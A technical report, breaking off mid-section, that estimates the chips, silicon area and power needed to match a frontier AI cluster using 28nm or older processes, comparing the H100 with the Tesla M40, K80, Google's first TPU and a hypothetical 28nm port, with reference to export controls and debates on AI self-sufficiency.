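# Matching a Frontier AI Cluster with 28nm or Older Chips: Wafers, Racks and Megawatts

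## What is being matched, and with what?

The largest AI systems of 2026 run on clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised processors on one site, networked so that they can work on the same task. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of those processors on its newest production lines. Many other factories run older lines, of the kinds the industry labels 28nm, 40nm or 65nm. They cannot make the same chips, but they can make slower ones in quantity, and in principle enough slow chips can do as many calculations a second as a smaller number of fast ones. The slow chips would need more silicon, floor space and electricity. How much more is mostly a matter of arithmetic, though some of the inputs are uncertain.

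The comparison matters to people who study whether AI systems could ever do without human industry. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-measurement organisation METR, proposed a milestone she called a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories that would let them go on copying themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, gave a median of fifty years and doubted, among other things, that AI systems would have the unwritten know-how that keeps chip factories going. If older factories are easier to run than new ones, the difficulty and expense of relying on them bear on that disagreement. The comparison also matters to analysts of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China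 since October 2022, and the effect depends partly on how well a country can manage with the chips it makes itself. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that using older AI chips raises cost and delay by an order of magnitude or more.

### Why an older process costs more

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, named after a length in nanometres. The number was once the length of a real part of the transistor, the microscopic switch used in digital circuits. It is now more of a label, but a smaller number still means smaller, more tightly packed transistors.

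A factory (a "fab") prints many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate dies. A circuit that multiplies two numbers needs about the same number of transistors on any node. On an older node those transistors cover more of the wafer, so each wafer carries fewer multipliers. Each multiplier also uses more energy. Switching a transistor means charging the capacitance C of the transistor and its wiring to a voltage V, which takes energy in proportion to C × V², and older nodes have more capacitance and usually a higher voltage. Larger transistors also switch more slowly.

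*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives estimates for five fairly recent nodes, taking 12nm as 1:

| | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost of a transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

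Compared with 5nm, the node the article gives for Nvidia's H100 chip, the same circuit at 12nm takes about 4.5 times the area and 2.3 times the power, and its signals take twice as long. Older wafers are cheaper, so each transistor costs only a little under twice as much. The gaps in area, power and speed are wider still at 28nm, which is older than any node in the table.

"Mature node" here means 28nm or older. A good practical reason to draw the boundary there is that 28nm lines don't need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading nodes require and only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC began volume production at 28nm in 2011, and lines of that age still have plenty of work, typically making car controllers, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, display drivers and camera image processors. According to Stratechery's *Chips and China*, old fabs last so long because most of TSMC's customers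 did not need the newest process and kept ordering the same chip for as long as they made the product that used it. A fab therefore kept earning money after TSMC had paid it off. A new leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to the LessWrong post *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*.

### What a frontier cluster contains

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package, where they hold the numbers it is working on and feed them to it quickly. HBM is the most expensive part of the package, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by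 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing. A model too big for one chip is split across many, and those chips have to keep exchanging results over a network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server gives 72 GPUs fast links to one another, and switches connect the servers across the building.

IT power is the power drawn by all this computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and conversion losses, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Epoch AI gives multipliers for a site full of GB200 hardware at full load. For each watt the GPUs draw, the servers draw 1.53 watts, because they also contain CPUs, storage and links. Each server watt corresponds to 1.14 watts of IT power, which includes switches and management machines, and each watt of IT power corresponds to 1.4 watts of facility power. Multiplying these gives 2.44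 watts of facility power per GPU watt, so the GPUs account for about 41% of the total.

That 1.4 is a peak figure, for hot days with every machine running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses it as the default for most sites and uses 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies. Annual averages are lower. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, and specialised AI sites in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023, according to a national survey of data-centre energy use cited in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

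### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for their number to measure a cluster, so it is better to compare how many calculations clusters can do per second, using numbers of the same length. FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. FP16 uses the same scheme in 16 bits, with less range and accuracy. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software must track their scale. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and less memory, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the length roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Neural networks work well enough with the reduced accuracy that most frontier training, as far as Epoch AI can tell, now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers.

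This report defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, the peak throughput of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI bases the same unit on the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The two definitions agree for an H100, which does 8-bit work at twice its 16-bit rate. They can differ for other chips, which adds some uncertainty when comparing Epoch AI's figures for real sites with a 16-bit estimate. The 16-bit basis is better for a comparison with 28nm because GPUs of that era had no 8-bit floating-point hardware.

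### The largest sites and the two reference clusters

In late 2026 Epoch AI puts these five sites at the top by IT power. The last column is simple division.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100e | IT watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 878 |
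| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 827 |

Epoch AI works these out from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that about 80% of its IT-power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is 890 to 1,740 MW. The ranking of the largest sites is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. A site's total also overstates the power any one training run there is likely to use, because average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity and an owner may split the site among many jobs and customers.

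According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the Abilene site in Texas held 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips on 1 November 2026, each worth about 3.4 H100e on the 8-bit count. At 72 to a rack, they would fill 4,200 racks. Huawei lost access to TSMC under the export controls and now gets its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100e, about two and a half times the figure at Abilene. Chip design and manufacturing process each account for part of that difference.

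Two round numbers can represent the frontier. Cluster A is 100,000 H100e, which Epoch AI gives as the single-site record in September 2024, held by Colossus 1 in Memphis. Cluster B is 1,000,000 H100e, about the size of Abilene in November 2026 and two-thirds the size of Colossus 2.

### From throughput to wafers and megawatts

All the H100e figures are peaks, which assume that every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle. Utilisation is the share of that peak a chip achieves on real work. It is often low because the multipliers sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. *Defying Moore* uses a low threshold, counting an operation as limited by arithmetic once it keeps a GPU's matrix hardware more than 20% busy.

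Idle multipliers narrow the gap between old and new chips, and the article builds a case on this. Its model divides a program's running time into work that waits on arithmetic, work that waits on memory bandwidth, and work that waits on latency (the delay before data starts to arrive). Moving a design from 12nm to 3nm speeds up the arithmetic 14.5 times, 6.7 from density and 2.165 from faster switching. The bandwidth part gains nothing, on the assumption that both chips can have the same memory. Latency gains about 2.6 times in the middle case. A language model spends roughly 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on bandwidth and 10% on latency, so:

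speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no latency would only bring it to 3.8. The model has some support from real hardware, since it predicted a 2.3-fold gain between two generations of Nvidia GPU for the language model BERT, and the measured gain was 2.1. But the result depends heavily on the memory assumption, and the United States and its allies control exports of HBM too, so someone confined to old factories may not have it. The calculation also starts from 12nm, so it is at best weak evidence about 28nm.

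The candidates for the old side of the comparison are quite different. The historical 28nm GPU is a graphics processor that was actually sold, such as Nvidia's Tesla M40 of 2015. The 28nm port is a hypothetical remake of the H100's design at 28nm, split across several chips because the enlarged circuit would not fit on one. It would take a real redesign, because engineers design a chip for one particular node using a kit that the fab supplies, as *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains. The 28nm integer chip is a purpose-built 8-bit accelerator like Google's first TPU, designed for running finished models, not training them.

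For each of these, the estimate is one chain:

- chips = target throughput ÷ (peak throughput per old chip × its utilisation)
- wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)
- IT power = chips × watts per chip × server overhead × IT overhead
- facility power = IT power × PUE

Target throughput is the cluster's H100e count times 10¹⁵, times the modern cluster's utilisation. If the old cluster has the same utilisation, that factor cancels and peak throughput is enough for the comparison. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The port needs several dies to do the work of one H100, so the wafer count has to include all of them.

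As a baseline, an H100 draws up to 700 W. Epoch AI puts the server overhead for H100 systems at 1.82, compared with 1.53 for the newer GB200. Multiplying by that overhead, and by 1.14 for the rest of the IT equipment, gives about 1,450 W per H100. Cluster A built from H100s would therefore need about 145 MW of IT power, or about 203 MW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.4. Cluster B would need ten times as much on the same hardware, but newer chips use less power per H100e. At the 800–900 W per H100e of most of the 2026 sites, Cluster B would need 800–900 MW of IT power.

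Errors multiply along the chain of estimates, and some affect more of the results than others. Overstating the yield of a 28nm line makes the wafer estimate too low but doesn't change the power estimate, while overstating an old chip's useful throughput by a factor of two halves the estimates of chips, wafers and megawatts.

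## How many 28nm chips equal one modern accelerator?

The chip to match is Nvidia's H100. Nvidia rates it at 700 W and 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second, or 989 teraFLOPS (TFLOPS). According to the think tank IFP, it contains one logic die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC makes the die on a 5nm-class process, with 80 billion transistors in 814 mm².

Matching one H100 takes 17 to about 350 chips made at 28nm, depending on which chip is used, and those chips would draw between 1.6 and 53 kW. All the power figures below cover only the accelerators, not servers, switches or cooling.

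### Graphics processors of the 28nm era

The Tesla M40 of 2015 was among the best data-centre GPUs that Nvidia sold at 28nm. Its die measures 601 mm² and has 8 billion transistors. It draws up to 250 W and peaks at 6.8 TFLOPS in FP32. Dividing gives:

- 989 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 145 chips per H100e
- 145 × 250 W ≈ 36 kW per H100e

That is about 52 times the power of an H100 and 107 times the area of its logic die.

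The K80, another 28nm Nvidia product, gives a similar answer. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with Google's own chip in Google's data centres. A K80 card contains two dies of 561 mm², and each die peaked at 2.8 TFLOPS and 150 W as Google ran it. Matching an H100 would take 353 of those dies and 53 kW. Google had switched off Boost mode, which raises the clock speed, because the extra heat would have meant fitting fewer cards in each server. With Boost on, the card reaches 8.7 TFLOPS, and at 300 W a card the total falls to 114 cards and 34 kW, close to the M40's 36 kW. The M40 figure works out at 37 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation, in line with the "<50 pJ" that *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (Marinella, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) gave for GPU clusters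 of the time.

The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets 32-bit arithmetic on the M40 against 16-bit arithmetic on the H100. A binary multiplier works like long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the common floating-point formats divide their bits. BF16, a 16-bit format Google introduced for neural networks, has more range than FP16 but less accuracy. Floating-point numbers also have an implied leading digit, so an FP32 multiplier multiplies 24 digits by 24. The last column below gives this product for each format.

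| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Digit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 |
| INT8 | none | none | 64 |

A chip designer can therefore fit four or five FP16 multipliers in roughly the space of one FP32 multiplier. But the M40's multipliers take only 32-bit inputs. The chip has to widen a 16-bit number to 32 bits before multiplying it, so most of the multiplier works on zeros. The M40's peak arithmetic rate therefore stays at 6.8 TFLOPS, although 16-bit numbers still take up less memory and move around the chip faster.

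Newer chips have had the same limitation. Google's TPU v5p, from 2023, peaks at 459 TFLOPS in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Its successor, Ironwood, peaks at 2,307 TFLOPS in 16-bit and 4,614 in 8-bit, and Jouppi and colleagues attribute the doubling to new hardware for 8-bit floating point.

The factor of 145 reflects number formats as well as the process. The H100 also has ordinary 32-bit units, which peak at 67 TFLOPS. On that measure, one H100 equals only ten M40s and does 3.5 times as much work per watt. Over the seven years between the chips, that is a doubling in work per watt every 3.9 years. This fits the longer record in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which collected specifications for 1,929 GPUs released since 2000 and found that operations per watt doubled every three to four years.

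The other factor of 15 comes from the H100's tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices in low-precision formats, which the M40 lacks. The count of 145 is therefore right for existing M40s, but it is a poor guide to what a 28nm factory could produce today, because nobody designing an AI chip now would leave out tensor cores.

### Remaking the H100 at 28nm

The 28nm port keeps the H100's whole design, including the tensor cores, so it needs the same 80 billion transistors. An M40 die holds 8 billion, so the port would need ten dies of that size, or about 6,000 mm² of silicon.

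Ten dies would match the H100 only at the H100's clock speed. It reaches 989 TFLOPS at about 1.83 GHz, whereas the M40 reaches its peak at about 1.11 GHz. If the port runs no faster than the M40 did, it needs more dies to make up the difference:

dies = (80 ÷ 8) × (1.83 ÷ 1.11) ≈ 16.5

The 28nm port needs roughly 17 dies, or 9,900 mm² of silicon, per H100e. Each die has the same transistor count, clock speed and manufacturing process as an M40, so it seems reasonable to assume that it also draws 250 W. The port then draws 4.1 kW per H100e, about six times the power of an H100. The weak point is the assumption that the port's transistors switch as often as the M40's. A chip full of busy multipliers could well switch more of them on each cycle and draw more power.

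Scaling node by node gives a second estimate of the power. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, the same circuit uses 3.0 times as much power at 16nm as at 5nm (1.29 ÷ 0.43). TSMC advertised its 16nm process as using 70% less power than 28nm at the same speed, a further factor of 3.3. Multiplying the two factors gives ten times the H100's power, or 7 kW.

The factor of ten is probably on the high side, because foundries have an interest in making each new process look good. TechInsights' editorial *It's Getting Hot In Here* argues that foundries' claims of 20–30% less power per transistor at each new node leave out the rising resistance of thinner wires. Real products improve less than claimed, so going back to an older node should increase power by less than the claims imply. A range of 4 to 7 kW covers the estimates from both methods.

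The area estimate can also be checked against a model in CSET's 2020 report of what a foundry charges for the same large chip at different nodes. The article *analysts believe that a single tsmc 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduces four of the model's columns. The last row here is one price divided by the other.

| | 16/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
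| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Implied chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

In this model, the same design takes 5.9 times as much wafer area at 16nm as at 5nm, and *Defying Moore* puts the ratio at 5.3. TSMC claimed about twice the density for 16nm as for 28nm, so a 28nm circuit would take up 10.5 to 12 times its 5nm area. The port would then need 14 to 16 M40-sized dies instead of ten, before any allowance for clock speed. Real chips differ less, since the H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre and the M40 has 13 million, a ratio of 7.4. The gap is probably smaller because finished chips also contain memory and input-output circuits, which shrink less from node to node than logic does. Transistor counts from real chips seem the better basis for the estimate, but a port with less memory and more logic than an H100 could need 50% more silicon.

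In CSET's model, the 16nm version of a chip costs only 1.4 times as much to buy as the 5nm version. But CSET's tenfold cost penalty for old chips covers a three-year life, as Saif Khan explained in the companion brief *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020). He counted everything at 16nm or below as leading-edge, so his old chips include 28nm. If manufacturing prices at 28nm are not very different from those at 16nm, electricity must account for most of the tenfold gap. This is consistent with a port drawing six to ten times the power.

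### Would the dies overheat?

A ten-die port running at the H100's clock speed seems unlikely to work. Its seven kilowatts would put 700 W on each 601 mm² die, or 1.16 W/mm². The H100 runs at 0.86 W/mm², including some heat from the memory stacks beside the die, while the M40 ran at 0.42 and the K80 at 0.27. The makers of the port's transistors also never intended them to run that fast.

Seventeen dies are much easier to cool. At 4 to 7 kW in total, each would draw 250 to 420 W, or 0.4 to 0.7 W/mm², which modern servers can handle. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the power of flagship GPUs had stalled at about 300 W because of the limits of air and water cooling, but Nvidia's next two generations reached 400–500 W and then 700 W, according to TechInsights. The 2019 paper also puts the typical heat density of GPUs at 1.2 to 1.8 W/mm², which would make even the ten-die version ordinary.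 The K80, M40 and H100 don't fit that range, so the figures for individual chips are a safer guide.

The port's designers could also use less power by using more silicon. Because of the V² in the switching energy, a lower supply voltage saves a lot of it, but the transistor also becomes slower as the voltage approaches the threshold at which it turns on. A standard approximation is

speed ∝ (V − Vₜ)^1.3 ÷ V

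where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ the threshold. Take a threshold of 0.4 V and lower the supply from 1.0 V to 0.7 V. Speed drops to 58% and switching energy to 49%. The port now needs 28 dies where it needed 17, and the power for switching halves.

Total power doesn't halve, because transistors leak a little current even when they aren't switching, and the port now has many more of them. The K80 gives some idea of the size of this. Jouppi and colleagues measured 25 W on an idle die and 98 W on a busy one, so perhaps a quarter of its working power was a standing cost. If a quarter of the port's 4.1 kW is leakage, the sum at 0.7 V is:

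- switching: 3.1 kW × 0.49 ≈ 1.5 kW
- leakage: 1.0 kW × 0.7 × 1.72 ≈ 1.2 kW (less voltage, more dies)
- total ≈ 2.7 kW

So 70% more silicon would cut electricity use by a third. That is worth doing if electricity is scarcer than chips, as it would be for someone with spare 28nm capacity and a weak grid connection. They might add even more silicon, though each addition would save less as leakage becomes a larger share of the power.

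### Arithmetic shrinks more than memory and wires

Scaling the whole 700 W by one number ignores that different parts of the chip improved at different rates. *ChipletPart* (2025), a paper on splitting designs across several dies, has logic shrinking about tenfold between 45nm and 10nm, and its cost model gives memory a separate, worse scaling factor. From Google's TPU v2 in 2017 to its Ironwood chip in 2025, peak 16-bit throughput per chip rose 50-fold, while the main on-chip memory grew only from 32 to 128 MiB on a considerably larger area of silicon. Jouppi and colleagues attribute this to the density of SRAM, the fast memory inside chips, rising more slowly than that of logic.

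Newer processes have cut the energy of moving data more slowly than the energy of arithmetic. This matters for the port because arithmetic is only part of the H100's energy use. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, laid out a standard 8-bit floating-point circuit for a 5nm-class process and simulated it gate by gate. Each multiply-accumulate (one multiplication, with the result added to a running sum) took 0.246 picojoules. Chipmakers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second is about 989 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. At 0.246 picojoules each, they would use about 243 W.

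The H100's own circuits may do better or worse, and the figure comes from a simulation by a company with a chip to promote. Taken at face value, it leaves about 457 W for memory, wires, control and leakage. If the arithmetic costs ten times as much at 28nm and the rest only five times as much, the port draws

243 W × 10 + 457 W × 5 ≈ 4.7 kW

The factor of five is a guess, but any factor below ten moves the estimate toward the lower end of the range.

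For some kinds of work, the process hardly affects the total energy used. The same paper measured an Nvidia B300 running a language model of 1.7 billion parameters for sixteen users at once. Each token (a word or piece of a word) took 347 millijoules, of which the arithmetic used 0.89. If the arithmetic had used ten times the energy and everything else had stayed the same, each token would have taken 8 millijoules more, an increase of a little over 2%. This is an extreme case, because a small model with few users leaves a big GPU mostly waiting. Training keeps far more of the multipliers busy, so the process matters much more.

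The estimates above understate the port's energy use because they leave out communication between dies. In the H100, the tensor cores exchange data across a single die, while in the port much of that traffic would have to pass from one die to another. Sending a bit off a chip takes roughly 1 to 10 pJ, compared with 0.6 pJ to send it across one. Good packaging can keep the extra energy small, but such packaging is itself an advanced technology.

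### A purpose-built 8-bit chip

Google put its first TPU into its data centres in 2015. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google had calculated in 2013 that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

The centre of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 units, each of which does one 8-bit integer multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. At 700 MHz that makes:

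65,536 × 700 million × 2 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Reading from on-chip memory takes far more energy than multiplying, so the designers had the chip read each number once and use it many times. The model's weights stay in the grid while the input data passes from one unit to the next, and the partial sums build up as they move through the grid. Engineers call this a systolic array. The grid takes up about a quarter of the die, the main memory buffer almost a third, and the control logic, which is much larger in a GPU, 2%.

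Dividing the H100's 8-bit peak by the first TPU's gives:

- 1,979 ÷ 92 ≈ 22 chips per H100e
- 22 × 75 W ≈ 1.6 kW per H100e

The TPUs needed to match one H100 would draw only 2.3 times its power. They would need at most 7,100 mm² of silicon, an upper bound because Google says only that the TPU die is no more than half the size of Intel's 662 mm² Haswell processor. Marinella and colleagues gave the TPU a more favorable energy figure of 430 femtojoules per operation by dividing 40 W, the power Google measured on a busy chip, by the chip's peak throughput. But the chip was running real programs well below its peak when Google measured that power. Using the 75 W rating instead gives 820 femtojoules, which is a fairer figure.

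The figure of 22 chips leaves out memory speed. Each TPU could read only 34 GB a second from the memory outside the chip, so 22 of them would have about 750 GB a second, less than a quarter of what one H100 has. Google tested the chip on six programs with 5 to 100 million weights each, tiny by 2026 standards, and memory speed already limited four of them.

The TPU also has no floating-point multipliers, and virtually all training in 2017 used floating point. It can handle 16-bit integers at a quarter of its full speed. At that speed, matching one H100e takes 43 chips and 3.2 kW, not far below the low estimate for the port.

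Jouppi and colleagues quote an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of an FP16 one. If switching to FP16 multipliers made the whole grid six times as large, it would go from a quarter of the old die to one and a half times the old die, and the chip as a whole would be 2.25 times as large. That is at most 745 mm², which is big but within what factories can print. Eleven of these chips would match an H100 in FP16, using about 8,000 mm² of silicon.

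The 8,000 mm² estimate is rough. Moving from integers to floating point increases the area of adders even more than that of multipliers, while the wiring and registers in the grid would grow by much less than six times. Still, the estimate is close to the port's 9,900 mm², and the two figures come from quite different starting points. It seems fair to expect a good floating-point design to need roughly 10,000 mm² of 28nm silicon per H100e, about twelve times the area of the H100's own die.

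### Going back to 40nm, 65nm and 90nm

Simple scaling rules give a rough idea of still older processes. In this range the name of a node tracks the physical dimensions fairly well, so the area of a circuit goes with the square of the node length, and its capacitance goes with the length itself. Typical supply voltages were about 1.0 V at 28nm and 40nm, 1.1 V at 65nm and 1.2 V at 90nm. For a 65nm version of the port:

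- silicon: (65 ÷ 28)² ≈ 5.4 times the 28nm figure
- energy: (65 ÷ 28) × (1.1 ÷ 1.0)² ≈ 2.8 times the 28nm figure

Compared with 28nm, the same steps give 2.0 times the silicon and 1.4 times the energy at 40nm, and 10.3 times the silicon and 4.6 times the energy at 90nm. The area rule would greatly overestimate the shrink at newer nodes. It predicts a 20-fold shrink from 45nm to 10nm, while *ChipletPart* gives about tenfold.

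These multipliers leave out clock speed. Sun and colleagues found that GPU clocks tripled in their data, from around 600 MHz. At 600 MHz, a 90nm port would need nearly twice as many dies as the rule implies. Its total power would change much less, because each slower chip draws less, so the extrapolation is more reliable for energy than for die count.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The port's silicon and die counts below use M40-sized dies at the M40's clock speed.

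| Chip | Node | Arithmetic | Chips per H100e | Silicon (mm²) | Power (kW) | Power relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5nm class | FP16 | 1 | 814 | 0.7 | 1 |
| K80 die, no Boost | 28nm | FP32 | 353 | 198,000 | 53 | 76 |
| Tesla M40 | 28nm | FP32 | 145 | 87,000 | 36 | 52 |
| H100 port | 28nm | FP16 | 17 | 9,900 | 4–7 | 6–10 |
| First TPU | 28nm | 16-bit integer | 43 | up to 14,200 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
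| First TPU | 28nm | INT8 | 22 | up to 7,100 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| H100 port | 40nm | FP16 | 34 | 20,000 | 6–10 | 8–14 |
| H100 port | 65nm | FP16 | 89 | 53,000 | 12–20 | 16–28 |
| H100 port | 90nm | FP16 | 170 | 102,000 | 19–32 | 27–46 |

The M40 and the INT8 TPU are both 28nm chips from 2015, yet their power per H100e differs by a factor of more than 20. On these figures, a 65nm chip with the H100's design would use far less power per H100e than an M40, and even a 90nm version would use slightly less. Between 28nm and 5nm, the process accounts for a factor of six to ten in power, and chip design accounts for the rest.

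An H100 has ten times as many transistors as an M40 and a clock 1.65 times as fast, which together explain a factor of 16.5 of the 145-fold difference in arithmetic throughput. The remaining factor of 8.8 comes from each transistor doing more arithmetic per cycle. Shorter number formats account for about half of that factor on a logarithmic scale, or somewhat more, because an FP16 multiplier needs between a fifth and a quarter as many digit products as an FP32 one. Tensor cores account for most of the rest because they omit much of the circuitry a GPU needs to run general programs.

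Google's TPU fits 25 times as many multiply-accumulate units as a K80 die into less than 60% of the area, but it does so by giving up floating point, flexibility and fast external memory. The INT8 row therefore makes 28nm chips look best but is also the least comparable with the H100.

For someone with a working 28nm line and competent chip designers, the port is the best single guide, and they can improve the design from there. *Defying Moore* makes that case for 12nm. The M40 figures apply to someone limited to existing chips, who would have to find 14.5 million M40s to match Cluster A, at 145 for each H100e.

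## Could millions of old chips work as one cluster?

A cluster of 14.5 million M40s, or of 1.7 million dies of the 28nm port, would match Cluster A only if its chips stayed as busy as H100s. That depends on whether the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit in the chips' memory, and on how quickly the memory and the network deliver data. If the memory or the network falls short, the cluster would need more chips than the peak figures imply.

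Old GPUs have plenty of memory for the little arithmetic they do, but the memory on Google's first TPU is far too slow. The network is harder to judge. The best evidence is a simulation of 16 million graphics cards from 2012, which gave surprisingly good results.

### Memory size and speed

The H100's memory figures below come from NVIDIA's product page, the M40's from an NVIDIA data sheet (2016), and the TPU's from Jouppi and colleagues. The last three rows show how many old chips equal one H100 on each measure.

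| | H100 | Tesla M40 | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 12 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 288 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 24 ms | 42 ms | 250 ms |
| Peak multiply-accumulates in the time one number takes to arrive | 300 | 47 | 1,350 |
| Chips to match an H100's arithmetic | 1 | 145 | 22 |
| Chips to match its memory size | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Chips to match its memory speed | 1 | 12 | 99 |

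The GPUs have enough memory. The 145 M40s that match one H100's arithmetic speed have 22 times its memory and 12 times its memory speed. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB, which fits on 167 M40s. Training needs several times more, because each weight comes with a gradient (the direction to adjust it) and some running averages, but a cluster of millions of cards has far more memory than that.

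Data transfer speed matters less if the program uses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiply-accumulates but moves only about 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out, so the chip does about n/3 multiply-accumulates per number moved. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that an H100 needs matrices of about 900 rows to keep its tensor cores busy. The same calculation gives only about 140 rows for an M40.

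That difference helps when more chips share the same job. If 145 M40s split a 900 × 900 × 900 multiplication, each gets a block about 170 on a side, since 145 is roughly 5.3 cubed. The blocks are still big enough for the M40's memory to keep up.

The port is a closer call, because each of its dies does nearly nine times the arithmetic of an M40. With the M40's GDDR5 graphics memory, 17 dies would have 4.9 TB/s between them, more than an H100 has, without needing HBM. To run at peak, each die would need blocks of about 600 on a side. Splitting the 900-sided job 17 ways gives blocks of only 350, so memory would limit the dies to a bit under 60% of peak. But real training jobs are larger than that minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU training Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, multiplied matrices of 12,288 × 6,144 × 2,048. Split 17 ways, a job that size would still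 give blocks of about 2,100 on a side. So the port could probably manage with GDDR5 for training, though someone would have to make that memory too.

The first TPU is in much worse shape. It keeps its input data on the chip and reads only weights from outside, so it reaches full speed only when the program applies each weight to about 1,350 inputs at once. Google's services had to answer users within milliseconds and couldn't wait to collect that many. Its most heavily used type of program applied each weight to 168 or 200 inputs. At 200, the ceiling is:

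34 billion weights a second × 200 inputs × 2 operations ≈ 13.6 trillion operations a second

Google measured 12.3 trillion on that program, against a peak of 92 trillion. The mean over all six programs was 21.4 trillion, or 23% of peak. At 23%, it would take 95 TPUs to equal one fully busy H100, compared with 22 based on the peak figures. That is close to the estimate of 99 based on memory speed alone. At 75 W each, 99 TPUs would draw 7.4 kW, slightly above the high estimate for the port.

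K80 dies also fell short of their peak speed, but by less than the TPU did. In theory, a TPU does 33 times as many operations a second as a K80 die, but it ran Google's programs only 13 to 15 times as fast.

The TPU's slow memory is easy to fix. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a version of the chip, on the same process, with the K80's GDDR5 memory. Each weight would then need only 250 inputs to keep the multipliers busy, which implies about 184 GB/s. Average performance rose by a factor of 2.6 or 3.9, depending on how they weighted the programs, and by 1.9 or 3.2 after allowing for host computer delays. The die would have grown by about 10% and drawn about 10 W more. Eighteen such chips match an H100's memory speed, so the 22 needed to match its arithmetic are enough, at about 1.9 kW. In the same model, enlarging the grid to 512 × 512 multipliers made performance slightly worse, because many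 matrices don't divide evenly into pieces that large and part of the grid does no useful work.

### Splitting one model across many chips

Each training step processes a batch of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training repeats this perhaps a million times or more. There are three main ways to divide the work of each step among chips.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update.

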